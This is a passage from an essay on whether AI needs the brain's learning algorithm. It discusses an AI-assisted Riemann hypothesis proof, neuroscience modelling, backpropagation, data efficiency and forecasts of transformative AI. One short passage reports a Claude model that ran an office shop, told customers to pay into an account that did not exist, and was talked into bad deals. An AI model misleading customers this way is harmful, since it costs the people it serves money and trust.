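Byrnes's most interesting comparison was with the Riemann hypothesis. In June 2025, he noted that nobody had proved it, even though a million dollars and eternal fame had long awaited whoever did. He guessed that it was just hard, but saw no reason to conclude that the proof must be extraordinarily intricate, because many proofs look elegant in hindsight. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis seventeen months later.

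The proof was not elegant. Alpöge released it in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the ordinary mathematical version is 60,000 pages long and that Alpöge's earlier figure of 250,000 was a joke. Alpöge said that most of the length was probably unnecessary.

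He was right. Within five days Luke Sernau, some colleagues at Anthropic and Claude had rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and Rubinstein confirmed that it proves exactly the same theorems. Some of those lines are needed because a Lean proof has to establish published results that an ordinary paper would cite. People are now trying to write the argument out for human readers. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* mentions versions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, both written largely by AI. Rubinstein's guide is 265 pages so far, but its central inequality still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but omits the proof of one arithmetic bound.

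The plan of the proof is much shorter than the proof. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the plan consists of one hard estimate about prime numbers and two well-understood steps that turn the estimate into the result. To get the estimate for primes up to x, the proof uses chains of about √x theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. A specialist can understand this outline in an afternoon, but most of the work is in proving the estimate.

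So Byrnes's comparison holds up in part. The proof shows that capable people can fail for 167 years to find a well-defined and valuable answer. It doesn't yet show that the answer was simple, since the shortest complete version is still enormous. But the length of a first version is a poor guide to the length of the shortest one. The first version of the proof had 17 million lines, and within a week there was a version less than 1/200 as long. The first working version of the brain's algorithm might also be far longer than necessary. If the proof has a short plan and a thousand pages of necessary detail, it will be closer to Nielsen's idea of a simple explanation of intelligence than to a rule on a single page.

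Plenty of partial progress preceded the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had proved a version for a simpler kind of number system decades ago, and Alpöge and Claude started from one of those proofs. Anthropic says that in an earlier attempt, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a new, smaller result. In October OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that OpenAI's proof combined many ideas people had already toyed with but never put together, whereas the new one looked completely different at first glance.

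Even so, hardly anyone expected a proof so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and that forecasters with strong records gave a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include this one, by the end of 2026. If experts can be this wrong about when a precisely stated theorem will be proved, we should put even less trust in estimates of when an unknown learning algorithm will be found, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic.

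The proof counts more strongly against another of Byrnes's claims. He doubted that language models would discover the next kind of AI by themselves, and expected them to be useful research tools like Google. But Claude supplied decisive ideas for the proof, including the length of the chains of theta lifts. If the brain's algorithm is hard to find mainly because nobody has thought of the right combination of ideas, systems like Claude may find it sooner than people would have. Byrnes's second answer is that he is concerned with what happens after the discovery and doesn't much care who makes it.

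Learning algorithms, however, are much harder to check than proofs. A computer can check a finished proof in hours, and a wrong step fails at once. A wrong learning algorithm may fail only after weeks of training, and it may be hard to tell whether the algorithm, the data or a bug caused the failure.

### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

People looking for the brain's algorithm can study working examples of it, which mathematicians couldn't do with the proof. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested how much this helps by applying standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understood completely. The chip ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. It has 3,510 transistors, and a list of all their connections would fit in roughly 16 kilobytes. A simulation provided the state of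 every transistor at every moment while the chip started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*.

The researchers began by disabling one transistor at a time, as neuroscientists study patients or animals with brain damage. Losing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and losing any of another 1,565 made no difference. Some of the rest were essential to only one game, because they do simple jobs like adding that only that game happened to need while it was starting up. A careless researcher could have concluded that some of these transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

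Other methods were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors switched on most often at a particular screen brightness, much as a neuron in the visual cortex responds most strongly to a particular angle, but they were not directly involved in brightness. Average activity in different parts of the chip showed rhythms much like brain waves, but these were only by-products. A method for tracing influence between regions found some real connections but missed an obvious one. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to a few main patterns, they found the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. Both are real parts of how the chip works, but someone who knew only about them would still be far from understanding how it runs a program.

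The experiment is strong evidence that more data won't be enough, because Jonas and Kording had perfect recordings and a perfect wiring diagram of a chip far simpler than any brain region. It is weaker evidence that the brain's algorithm can't be found. Brain regions may be more clearly separated by function than this test allowed for, and the recordings covered only the start of each game, which may not be representative. Jonas and Kording also note that somebody who understood binary numbers might well find a circuit that adds by looking for one. Neuroscientists recognized temporal-difference learning in dopamine neurons in the same way, because they already knew the algorithm.

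Jonas and Kording make the same distinction between simple and complicated brains that Byrnes does. "If the brain is actually simple, then a human can guess a model," they write, and experiments can then test the guess. If it isn't, they think people may never guess the right model. They don't say how many guesses it would take if the brain is simple.

### Fly brains in software

Wiring diagrams of the fruit fly's brain allow a fairer test, because the fly is a real animal and nobody knew the answers in advance. Two theories of how animals detect motion had competed for half a century by 2017, when researchers published the wiring of part of the fly's motion-detecting circuit. Even this wiring diagram did not show which theory was right.

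Later models got more out of the wiring by combining it with other information. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network with 64 of the cell types in the fly's visual system, connected as in the real fly. The wiring diagram doesn't show how each type of cell responds or exactly how strong its connections are, so they set those values by training the network to estimate motion in videos. The network's cells then behaved much like the real ones recorded in 26 earlier studies, none of which were used in training. The researchers could therefore predict the cells' behavior from the wiring and the circuit's purpose together, which had not been possible from the wiring alone.

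The same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues modeled almost the entire fly brain, with more than 125,000 neurons. They gave every neuron the same simple firing rule and used only the wiring and the likely chemical type of each connection. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted many of the neurons that make a real fly extend its mouthparts to feed. But the model leaves out hormones, hunger and learning, and its neurons are silent unless something stimulates them. It can show which neurons a taste signal will reach, but not how a fly learns to avoid a smell that was followed by a shock.

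In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected this brain model to a simulated body that could walk, groom and feed. The brain model mostly selects actions, through a small number of output neurons, while separate control software computes the leg movements. The demonstration is therefore better evidence of how well the parts can be joined than of how much of the fly's behavior comes from its wiring.

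In 2025, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar found that artificial networks with identical connections, trained on the same task, could still differ in their internal activity, so wiring alone may not determine what a circuit does. Recording a small share of the neurons was often enough to predict the activity of the rest. This is encouraging for predicting activity in a brain that has already learned, but Byrnes needs the rule that changes the connections, and a snapshot of the connections doesn't contain that rule.

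### Systems built on ideas from the brain

Brain-inspired AI has had one enormous success, the neural network. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of the late 1950s was a network of simple units whose connections changed with experience, and newspapers expected it to walk, talk and reproduce itself. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* recounts that by 1971 most of the field had abandoned the approach for hand-written rules, yet every large language model now descends from it. Convolutional networks, which led the revival of image recognition in 2012, descend from a 1980 network that Kunihiko Fukushima based on studies of the visual cortex in cats. In both cases engineers took a broad idea about structure from biology and later trained the resulting networks with backpropagation, which most neuroscientists doubt the brain uses in that form.

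Attempts to follow the cortex more closely have achieved less. Jeff Hawkins founded the company Numenta in 2005 to work out what the cortex does and implement it in software. Its successor is the Thousand Brains Project, a nonprofit whose open-source system is called Monty, after Vernon Mountcastle. Monty consists of modules modeled on the cortex's repeating columns. Each module learns the shapes of objects by moving a sensor over them, and the modules vote on what they are sensing. In 2025 Niels Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on 77 household objects. It recognized them from new angles, worked out their orientation, and learned new objects without forgetting earlier ones, which is difficult for ordinary neural networks. It also needed very little computation.

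Monty learns quickly without forgetting, as brains do and most AI systems don't, so it is the kind of partial success that could guide a search. But its developers built in much of the structure it uses to represent three-dimensional objects, so its good results with those objects don't show that the same modules could learn language or mathematics. After two decades of work, Hawkins and his colleagues still hope the modules can do this but haven't shown it.

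The Hierarchical Reasoning Model got much more attention. Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence released it in 2025 and described it as inspired by how different brain regions work at different speeds. It has a slow module for planning and a fast one for working out the details. The model has only 27 million adjustable numbers, a tiny fraction of what a language model has, but it scored 40% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few colored grids. Several leading language models of the time scored lower.

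The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, examined where this score came from. The model scored 32% on puzzles the foundation had kept hidden. When the foundation replaced the two brain-inspired modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, performance changed by only about 5 percentage points. The model also repeatedly feeds its answer back into itself to improve it, and this less publicized feature mattered much more. The first such pass raised the score by 13 points. Most of the model's skill came from training on the example grids of the puzzles it would have to solve. It scored 31% when trained on those alone, compared with 41% after the full training.

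Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, then removed the hierarchy and the biological reasoning. Her Tiny Recursive Model uses a single two-layer network with 7 million adjustable numbers, and it scored 45% on the same test. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model did lead to the discovery that small networks can do well on such puzzles by repeatedly revising their answers. But people who cite it as evidence that copying the brain helps are crediting the wrong part of the model. The same problem arises with brain-inspired systems in general. When a researcher starts from the brain and ends up with something useful, the biology may have helped, or the researcher may have found a good engineering trick while testing it.

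More money is now going into alternatives to language models. Transformer reported in July 2026 that several prominent researchers had left leading AI companies because they believe people have some basic element of intelligence that training a transformer on text can't reproduce. Yann LeCun, who left Meta, is working on world models, which learn to predict what will happen in an environment. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, left Google DeepMind to build systems that learn from their own experience instead of human writing. The startup Flapping Airplanes, which raised $180 million in January 2026, wants to train models on far less data and treats the brain as proof that this can be done. All three use the brain as an existence proof but are looking for their own way to match it instead of copying the cortex layer by layer, so they could succeed without revealing what the cortex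 does.

### Why simulated cortex does so little

Byrnes takes the weakness of existing simulations as proof that nobody knows the cortex's algorithm. He originally wrote that simulations based on a correct theory "would" do everything a real cortex can, but changed the word to "could" after a reader objected that a real brain is also useless without years of experience and other people to learn from. The objection is serious because the perceptron also looked like a toy for decades, and much of what it needed was more layers, more data and faster hardware.

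Small size no longer explains the shortcomings of some of these simulations. In November 2025, a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions simulated a whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Fugaku supercomputer. The simulation produces realistic-looking activity, but it doesn't see, learn or decide anything. Nobody ran it long enough for that, because each simulated second takes up to 32 seconds to compute. At that rate, simulating the roughly six weeks in which a mouse grows up would take almost four years.

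In 2022 Guozhang Chen, Franz Scherr and Wolfgang Maass took a detailed model of the mouse's primary visual cortex, with about 52,000 neurons, and trained its connections until it could do five visual tasks, such as noticing when a picture changed. The same anatomy that had looked inert could compute something useful once its connections had suitable strengths. The researchers set those strengths with a version of backpropagation, so the experiment shows that realistic cortical circuits can perform such tasks but not how a mouse learns them.

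A simpler model could run on much less hardware than Fugaku. A mouse's brain has about a thousandth as many neurons as a person's, so scaling down Carlsmith's central estimate for the human brain suggests that about 10^12 FLOP/s should be enough to match it. A single gaming graphics card has been able to do that for more than a decade. Anyone with the right learning rule could by now have put it in a simulated mouse, let the mouse explore for a few simulated weeks, and watched it learn its way around a maze as quickly as a real one. No theory of the cortex has passed a test like that, and a lack of hardware doesn't explain why.

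So something important is probably missing, though not necessarily the learning rule. If Marblestone is right, a simulated mouse with a perfect cortex would still wander aimlessly without the signals that steer a real mouse toward what is worth learning. A poor simulated world could also spoil the experiment. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing several candidate learning rules, including backpropagation, with the same rewards, wiring and virtual maze, and comparing how much experience each rule needs. If every rule learned far more slowly than a mouse, the problem would more likely lie in the rewards, the wiring or the maze. If backpropagation did as well as the mouse, researchers would have much less reason to look for the brain's own rule.

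## What AI built without the brain's algorithm shows

Language models are by far the largest test of what backpropagation can do, and they have achieved much more than any simulation of the cortex. Engineers may not need the brain's algorithm, or they may have already found much of it by accident. Language models may also be a different kind of system with limits of its own, in which case the brain is still an example of what they lack.

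### Doing without the brain

Neuroscience influenced AI more in the early 2010s than it did later. DeepMind's 2013 program for playing Atari games stored its experiences and replayed them during training, and Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, traces this idea to the hippocampus. He writes that by about 2020 many researchers had accepted what the computer scientist Rich Sutton calls the bitter lesson, that simple, general methods with huge amounts of data and computation had outperformed methods people designed in detail, whether or not the details came from the brain. The transformer design used in the leading language models draws little on neuroscience.

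If these models become transformative, premises 2 and 3 of the argument from the brain will not have mattered. People would have reached general intelligence much as they reached flight, without learning how the natural version works. The news site Transformer reported in July 2026 that there was little hard evidence that scaling up would stop working soon.

The network's exact design may hardly matter either. Mamba and RWKV process text quite differently from transformers but do about as well at similar sizes, which fits Cannell's view that many methods work once there is enough computing power. But all of these networks learn by backpropagation to predict the same kind of text, so they could share a weakness that a different learning algorithm wouldn't have.

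### Predicting brain activity from language models

Beren Millidge, a neuroscientist who moved into AI, has written that machine learning researchers have basically worked out many of the secrets of the cortex. He thinks the cortex learns mainly by predicting what it will sense next, much as a language model learns by predicting the next word. If he is right, people have already done most of the search that premise 3 requires, and whatever is still missing is elsewhere, perhaps in the training signals that Marblestone wants to study.

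The most direct evidence for a resemblance comes from brain recordings. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues at MIT gave 43 language models the same sentences and stories people had read or heard in earlier experiments. For each model, they fitted a linear formula to predict the recorded brain responses from the model's internal activity, then tested it on held-out material. In two of the three sets of recordings, the best models predicted nearly all the variation that the researchers thought was predictable. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting brain responses. A year later, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded from electrodes in nine epilepsy patients listening to a podcast and found signs that the brain also predicts upcoming words.

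"Nearly all" is less impressive than it sounds, because brain recordings are noisy. Schrimpf's team estimated that even a perfect model would reach a correlation of only about 0.3 with the best of the three sets. The score also depends on how researchers divide the data. Brain activity drifts slowly, so responses to neighboring sentences resemble each other regardless of meaning. If researchers fit the formula on one sentence and test it on its neighbor, it can score well just by picking up the drift. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalyzed the same recordings in 2024 and 2025. For people reading short passages, a dummy signal that encoded only how close together two sentences were outperformed the language models. When the researchers kept whole passages together, simple features such as sentence length and position accounted for much of the models' remaining predictive success.

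In 2025 Badr AlKhamissi, Schrimpf and colleagues followed models of eight sizes through training. The models' resemblance to the brain's language areas grew as they learned grammar, but it was much less closely related to their later gains in knowledge and reasoning. Once models predicted words better than people do, the resemblance no longer tracked further improvement in prediction. This makes sense if the language areas mostly handle language. Some people who lose nearly all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic and play chess, so even a perfect match with these areas would leave out a lot of human thought.

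Some real resemblance probably remains after these corrections, but it is weak evidence about how brains learn, because two systems that learn the same language by different rules should both end up representing its nouns and verbs.

### Whether brains do backpropagation

Backpropagation measures the error in a network's output, works backward through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed, and adjusts each connection accordingly. In 1989 Francis Crick objected that brains don't seem able to do this. The errors have to travel backward through connections exactly as strong as the forward ones, but a neuron sends its signals in one direction, and nobody knows how a separate set of return connections would stay matched to the originals.

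The match turned out to matter less than Crick thought. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues sent errors back through fixed random connections, and the network still learned because its forward connections gradually adjusted to suit the random ones. Two years later, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that this method and some related ones performed much worse than backpropagation on a large image-recognition task. Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and others suggested in 2020 that the cortex might instead get a result similar to backpropagation's by using feedback to nudge neurons toward better activity, with synapses learning from the size of the nudge.

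Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues at MIT have found some evidence for error signals that differ from neuron to neuron. They let mice control a display with a handful of neurons in the cortex, some of which moved it toward a reward and some away. Signals in the neurons' dendrites, the branches that receive input, came to differ depending on which way each neuron moved the display. A single reward signal broadcast to every neuron could not produce this difference, but learning rules other than backpropagation could.

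In 2020 Millidge and two colleagues showed that predictive coding, a theory in which neurons signal the difference between what they receive and what they expected, can approximate backpropagation. But in 2024 Yuhang Song, Millidge and colleagues argued that brains may use a better method than backpropagation. In their model, neurons first settle into the activity they should have had, and then the connections change to make it permanent. In simulations, networks trained this way learned faster from limited data and forgot less of what they had already learned. So even if the cortex and a language model have broadly similar learning objectives, the cortex may have a better way of changing its connections, which is what Byrnes thinks engineers lack.

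### Hinton's change of mind

Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation in the 1980s, spent decades trying to work out how the brain might do it or something better. As late as December 2022, he published a new learning method that he thought was more plausible for a brain. A few months later, he said he had changed his mind and that backpropagation was probably better than the brain's method.

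One of Hinton's reasons was that GPT-4 held far more factual knowledge than any person, even though he put it at roughly a trillion connections, about a hundredth as many as a brain has. He inferred that backpropagation packs knowledge into connections more efficiently than the brain's method does. His other reason was that thousands of identical copies of a digital model can each train on different data and then share what they learned by averaging the changes to their connections. People have to share knowledge by talking, and he estimates that a sentence carries only about a hundred bits.

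The argument about copying is right, but it favors digital hardware, not backpropagation. A program that ran the cortex's algorithm on ordinary chips could share its changes too, and Byrnes lists this among the ways to improve on a brain. The argument from GPT-4's knowledge doesn't account for how GPT-4 and the brain each acquired their knowledge. As Hinton points out, a person has plenty of connections but lives for only two or three billion seconds, so the brain has to learn as much as possible from limited experience and can use connections inefficiently. A language model has fewer connections and far more text. Backpropagation may be better than the brain's algorithm at compressing large amounts of text but worse at learning from a few hours of experience.

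### What a child hears and what a model reads

In a 1995 study, Betty Hart and Todd Risley estimated that young American children heard between about 3 and 11 million words a year, depending on the family. Researchers often use 100 million as a round figure for the number of words a child has heard by the age of 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times the child's total.

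The comparison is not quite fair, because Qwen3 also learned programming, chemistry and more than a hundred languages, while the child learned one or two languages and some schoolwork. The BabyLM Challenge allows a closer comparison by asking researchers to train models on no more than 100 million words. The winners of the first round, in 2023, did better on its tests of grammar and simple language tasks than some models trained on trillions of words. A model evidently doesn't need that much text to learn grammar, but nobody has yet built a model that can learn a trade after training on only 100 million words.

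Children also see, hear and touch things. Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. That adds up to about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model. If this visual data were the main explanation, children born blind should fall far behind in language and reasoning, and they mostly don't. Much of the data is also repetitive, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next.

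Another objection is that evolution gave the child a head start. The genome has room for at most tens of megabytes of inherited structure, but a small amount, well chosen, could greatly reduce the experience a child needs. Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist of OpenAI, discussed this objection in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever*, published on November 25, 2025. He accepts it for vision and movement, but argues that language, mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, and people still learn them quickly and reliably. He concludes that humans may have a better general way of learning. This is close to Byrnes's argument about rockets, though Sutskever reached it after years of building language models.

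"These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," Sutskever said. He compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and wins contests. Another student practices for 100 hours, also does well, and is likely to have the better career. Sutskever treats people as proof that machines could learn like the second student. The one possible obstacle he sees is that neurons might do more computation than researchers think. He said he had ideas about the missing principle but couldn't discuss them. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion and that the public knows little else about it.

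Human learning is good evidence that a machine could learn from much less data than current models do, but not that transformative AI must. A model trained on nearly all available text seldom needs to learn from few examples, so its inefficiency will matter mostly in areas with little training data.

### The claimed limit of imitation

Byrnes goes further in *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks existing human knowledge is a natural ceiling for language models because they get almost all their power from imitating human text. In Liron's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, recorded in February 2026, he explains that no animal imitates in this way. A model predicts the next word and outputs that prediction directly, whereas a child copying a word has to work out which mouth movements will make the sound. Models now also practice on problems and get rewards for correct answers, but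 Byrnes thinks most of their ability still comes from imitation.

Byrnes illustrates the limit of language models with a thought experiment about a sealed box. Millions of people left in the box for thousands of years with no outside help will invent language, science and an economy, since people did so on Earth. He doesn't think millions of language models in the box, with a virtual world to explore, would keep building new knowledge on top of new knowledge.

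His explanation is that a model's connections stop changing when training ends. In the comments under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he imagines a model that has never seen any linear algebra but has textbooks on the subject in front of it. The model produces each word in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and on every pass it has to work out matrix multiplication from scratch before it can understand eigenvectors. A student would change as she read, and after some weeks the same page would make sense to her. Byrnes predicts that the model could never build on the textbooks, however many notes it wrote, because it would have to work through the notes from scratch too.

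A commenter replies that the notes could be much better than the textbook. Training could teach a model to write explanations that its early layers can absorb almost at once, and to try another explanation when one fails. This method might be slow and clumsy, as the human invention of linear algebra was. The commenter also doubts that automating AI research requires learning this deep, because the field already has most of the concepts it needs. I don't think argument can settle this, and the experiment would be hard to do cleanly because matrices are used in so many fields, from statistics to computer graphics.

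Developers could also let the connections change. Liron suggests a system that takes notes on a model's work and retrains the model every few days. Another commenter points to a method that the Japanese company Sakana AI published in February 2026, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces an adjustment to the model's connections. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes him as believing that nobody can turn the later stages of a language model's training into real continual learning, and wonders whether he has good reasons. If somebody did, Byrnes could say that they had left the language-model paradigm, so it would help if he said in advance how much change would count as leaving it.

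### How much came from better learning

If Byrnes is right, language models should have improved mainly through more and better data, and much less through better ways of learning from it. He argues that they did in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which questions Epoch AI's estimate of threefold algorithmic progress a year.

He relies on Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), who tried in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to account for an estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main innovations from small models to see how much each one helped, and could explain less than a factor of 10. Other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of 10. Much of the remainder seems to come from the transformer, whose advantage over earlier networks grows as models get bigger. Developers therefore gained more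 from the same invention each time they built a larger model, even without improving on it.

Byrnes concludes that, apart from the transformer and one correction to the balance between model size and data, better learning algorithms have probably saved less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check, he considers nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He guesses that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better learning algorithms by 5, technical optimization by 2.5, and better data by 8, but says he has no experience of training language models.

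MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a very different estimate. It finds that the computation needed to catch up with an earlier model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. But models that catch up have often been trained on the outputs of stronger ones, which Byrnes counts as better data, so the two estimates may be compatible.

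The finding seems to support Byrnes's claim that language models depend on data, but it also poses a problem for him. If thousands of well-paid researchers have cut the data needed by less than a factor of 10 in eight years, while the child's example suggests that a far larger saving exists, then that saving must be very hard to find with their current approaches.

### What models did in 2026

Mathematics is a good place to test the prediction that AI cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that no single AI result was a world-beating breakthrough, though some were good enough for professional journals. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorted the year's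 advances into counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove and new uses of known techniques. It gave Claude's unsuccessful attempt on the Riemann hypothesis as one example of AI's limits, but Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis three months later.

Taken literally, the ceiling no longer holds, because nobody had written down a proof for Claude to imitate. Byrnes had already retreated to a narrower claim by February, when he told Liron that a language model might well come up with an important new concept if people had done the groundwork. He doubted that it could then hold on to the concept, explore it for months and build the next one on it.

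The proof is harder to reconcile with that than the year's earlier results, because most lines of its enormous first version depended on other lines written after Claude was trained. Claude evidently built on new work that it kept in files. But a proof checker confirmed every step, so Claude could rely on a result without remembering why it was true, and the main tool, theta lifts, was decades old. Most of the first version was unnecessary, as one would expect from a system that accumulates results without looking for the concept that would shorten them. Claude also helped shorten the proof, however, so even that weakness may not last.

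The sociologist Harry Collins draws a similar line in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, written just after OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. He accepts that computers can make discoveries in closed spaces, such as games or clean sets of data, including discoveries that people never could. But science also requires agreeing on what counts as data, and he thinks that only members of a scientific community can invent the language for this. In the 1980s, a program called BACON seemed to rediscover Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but people had given it data that already fitted them. Collins is right that a proof is a closed problem. His case for a permanent limit is weaker, because AI systems already exchange ideas with scientists all day, and he would need to explain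 what keeps them from becoming members of the community.

Software gives a second test. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. When Liron suggested to Byrnes in February that the figure might have reached fourteen hours, Byrnes said he had never had a strong view but supposed he would have been surprised. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reported in November that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

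Byrnes warns against generalizing from code, because AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on specialized data and practice problems, much of it for programming. He guesses that he would still beat a model at using a strange programming language that he had spent a year inventing and never put online. This would be easy to test. A 27-hour task is also short enough for a model to keep its notes in context, whereas he expects trouble when new knowledge builds up over months. If horizons keep doubling at the same rate, they will reach a working year of 2,000 hours in the fall of 2028. If progress hasn't slowed by then, his explanation will be in serious doubt.

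His forecast looks worst so far on AI research. OpenAI's agents now often finish research tasks alone, which no search engine does, so the comparison with Google no longer fits. People still choose most of the questions, and nobody knows whether completing short tasks will lead to a new paradigm.

### Running a company

Byrnes no longer says that language models will plateau. He told Liron that it was never the right word, since chess programs also keep getting better at chess. He means that language models will never match a human brain on some dimensions. He still believes this, and that a different paradigm will eventually replace them, though he admitted that he couldn't tell which of the remaining gaps would soon close. The new wording is more accurate but harder to refute, because almost any success can turn out to be on a dimension that his claim doesn't cover.

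His test of whether an AI can build a billion-dollar company unaided is at least definite. As of early December 2026, nobody has reported an AI that has passed it. The closest experiments are tiny. In 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office, where it sold goods at a loss and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. By December of that year, with newer models and better tools, the shop mostly made money, though people could still talk the model into bad deals.

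AI's failure to pass the test so far is weak evidence for Byrnes's view. Even the fastest-growing companies usually need a few years to reach a billion dollars, and models that can work alone for a day have existed for only months. An AI also can't legally own shares or sign a lease, so a person has to be formally involved. Hardly any individual human could pass either, although Byrnes would reply that groups of people regularly do, unlike groups of language models.

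A smaller business would be a better test of his theory. In the interview, he says that ordinary people, not just geniuses, do the kind of learning he has in mind, such as when they get better at packing groceries. Suppose a model with fixed connections ran an unusual shop for two years, in a trade little had been written about, and was clearly better at it in the second year than in the first. That would count heavily against his theory, even if the shop earned only a modest income.

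## Rival estimates of feasibility

Nobody can yet run the experiments that would settle how capable language models will become or whether the cortex runs a short algorithm. People who have to plan therefore rely on probabilities, and published estimates range from 0.4% by 2043 to more than 50% by the end of 2027. Much of that gap exists because the forecasts are of different events. Some of it exists because forecasters disagree about what the brain is evidence of. One uses it to estimate what a mind costs to run, another treats it as a reason to expect a new kind of AI, and several leave it out.

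### Ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their essay for a 2023 contest held by Open Philanthropy. The judges estimated a roughly 10% to 45% chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work as cheaply as people by 2043. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. Sanders had a doctorate in applied physics, had studied new kinds of transistor, and worked at OpenAI. The essay's ten conditional probabilities follow.

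| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| People find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| People invent cheap, capable robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail the project | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
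| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Evidence from the brain matters most for the first three steps, whose probabilities multiply to 3.8%. But a reader who was certain of those three and accepted the estimates for the other seven would still get an overall probability of only about 10%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that any such method is "almost fated to produce low odds." They defend theirs by saying that the steps don't assume any particular design, and that they allowed for success at one step making later ones easier. For example, they assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than the world of 2023 did.

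For their third step, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. They gave an 80% chance that AGI would need between a ten-thousandth of that and ten thousand times as much. They also judged that the computers of 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and expected at most a hundredfold improvement within fifteen years. Combining the compute and cost estimates gave them 16% for this step. They therefore concluded that a mind would probably cost too much to employ, whereas Byrnes, also reasoning from the brain, concludes that one will run on a gaming PC.

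### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano, who had argued that AI progress would be gradual, replied online at length, and Sanders answered him point by point. Christiano first asked whether the 60% was the chance of finding an algorithm that works with unlimited computation or one that works with an affordable amount. Sanders said he meant algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computation. Christiano still couldn't see how to separate this step from the one about costs. He thought that the machine learning of 2013, given far more computation and some fiddling, could have done more or less everything that the systems of 2023 did. If so, there is no definite point at which researchers have the algorithm, because a worse one will do if computation is cheap enough. Premises 3 and 4 of the argument from the brain have the same problem, since whether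 a clumsy version of the cortex's algorithm counts as a success depends on how cheap the hardware is.

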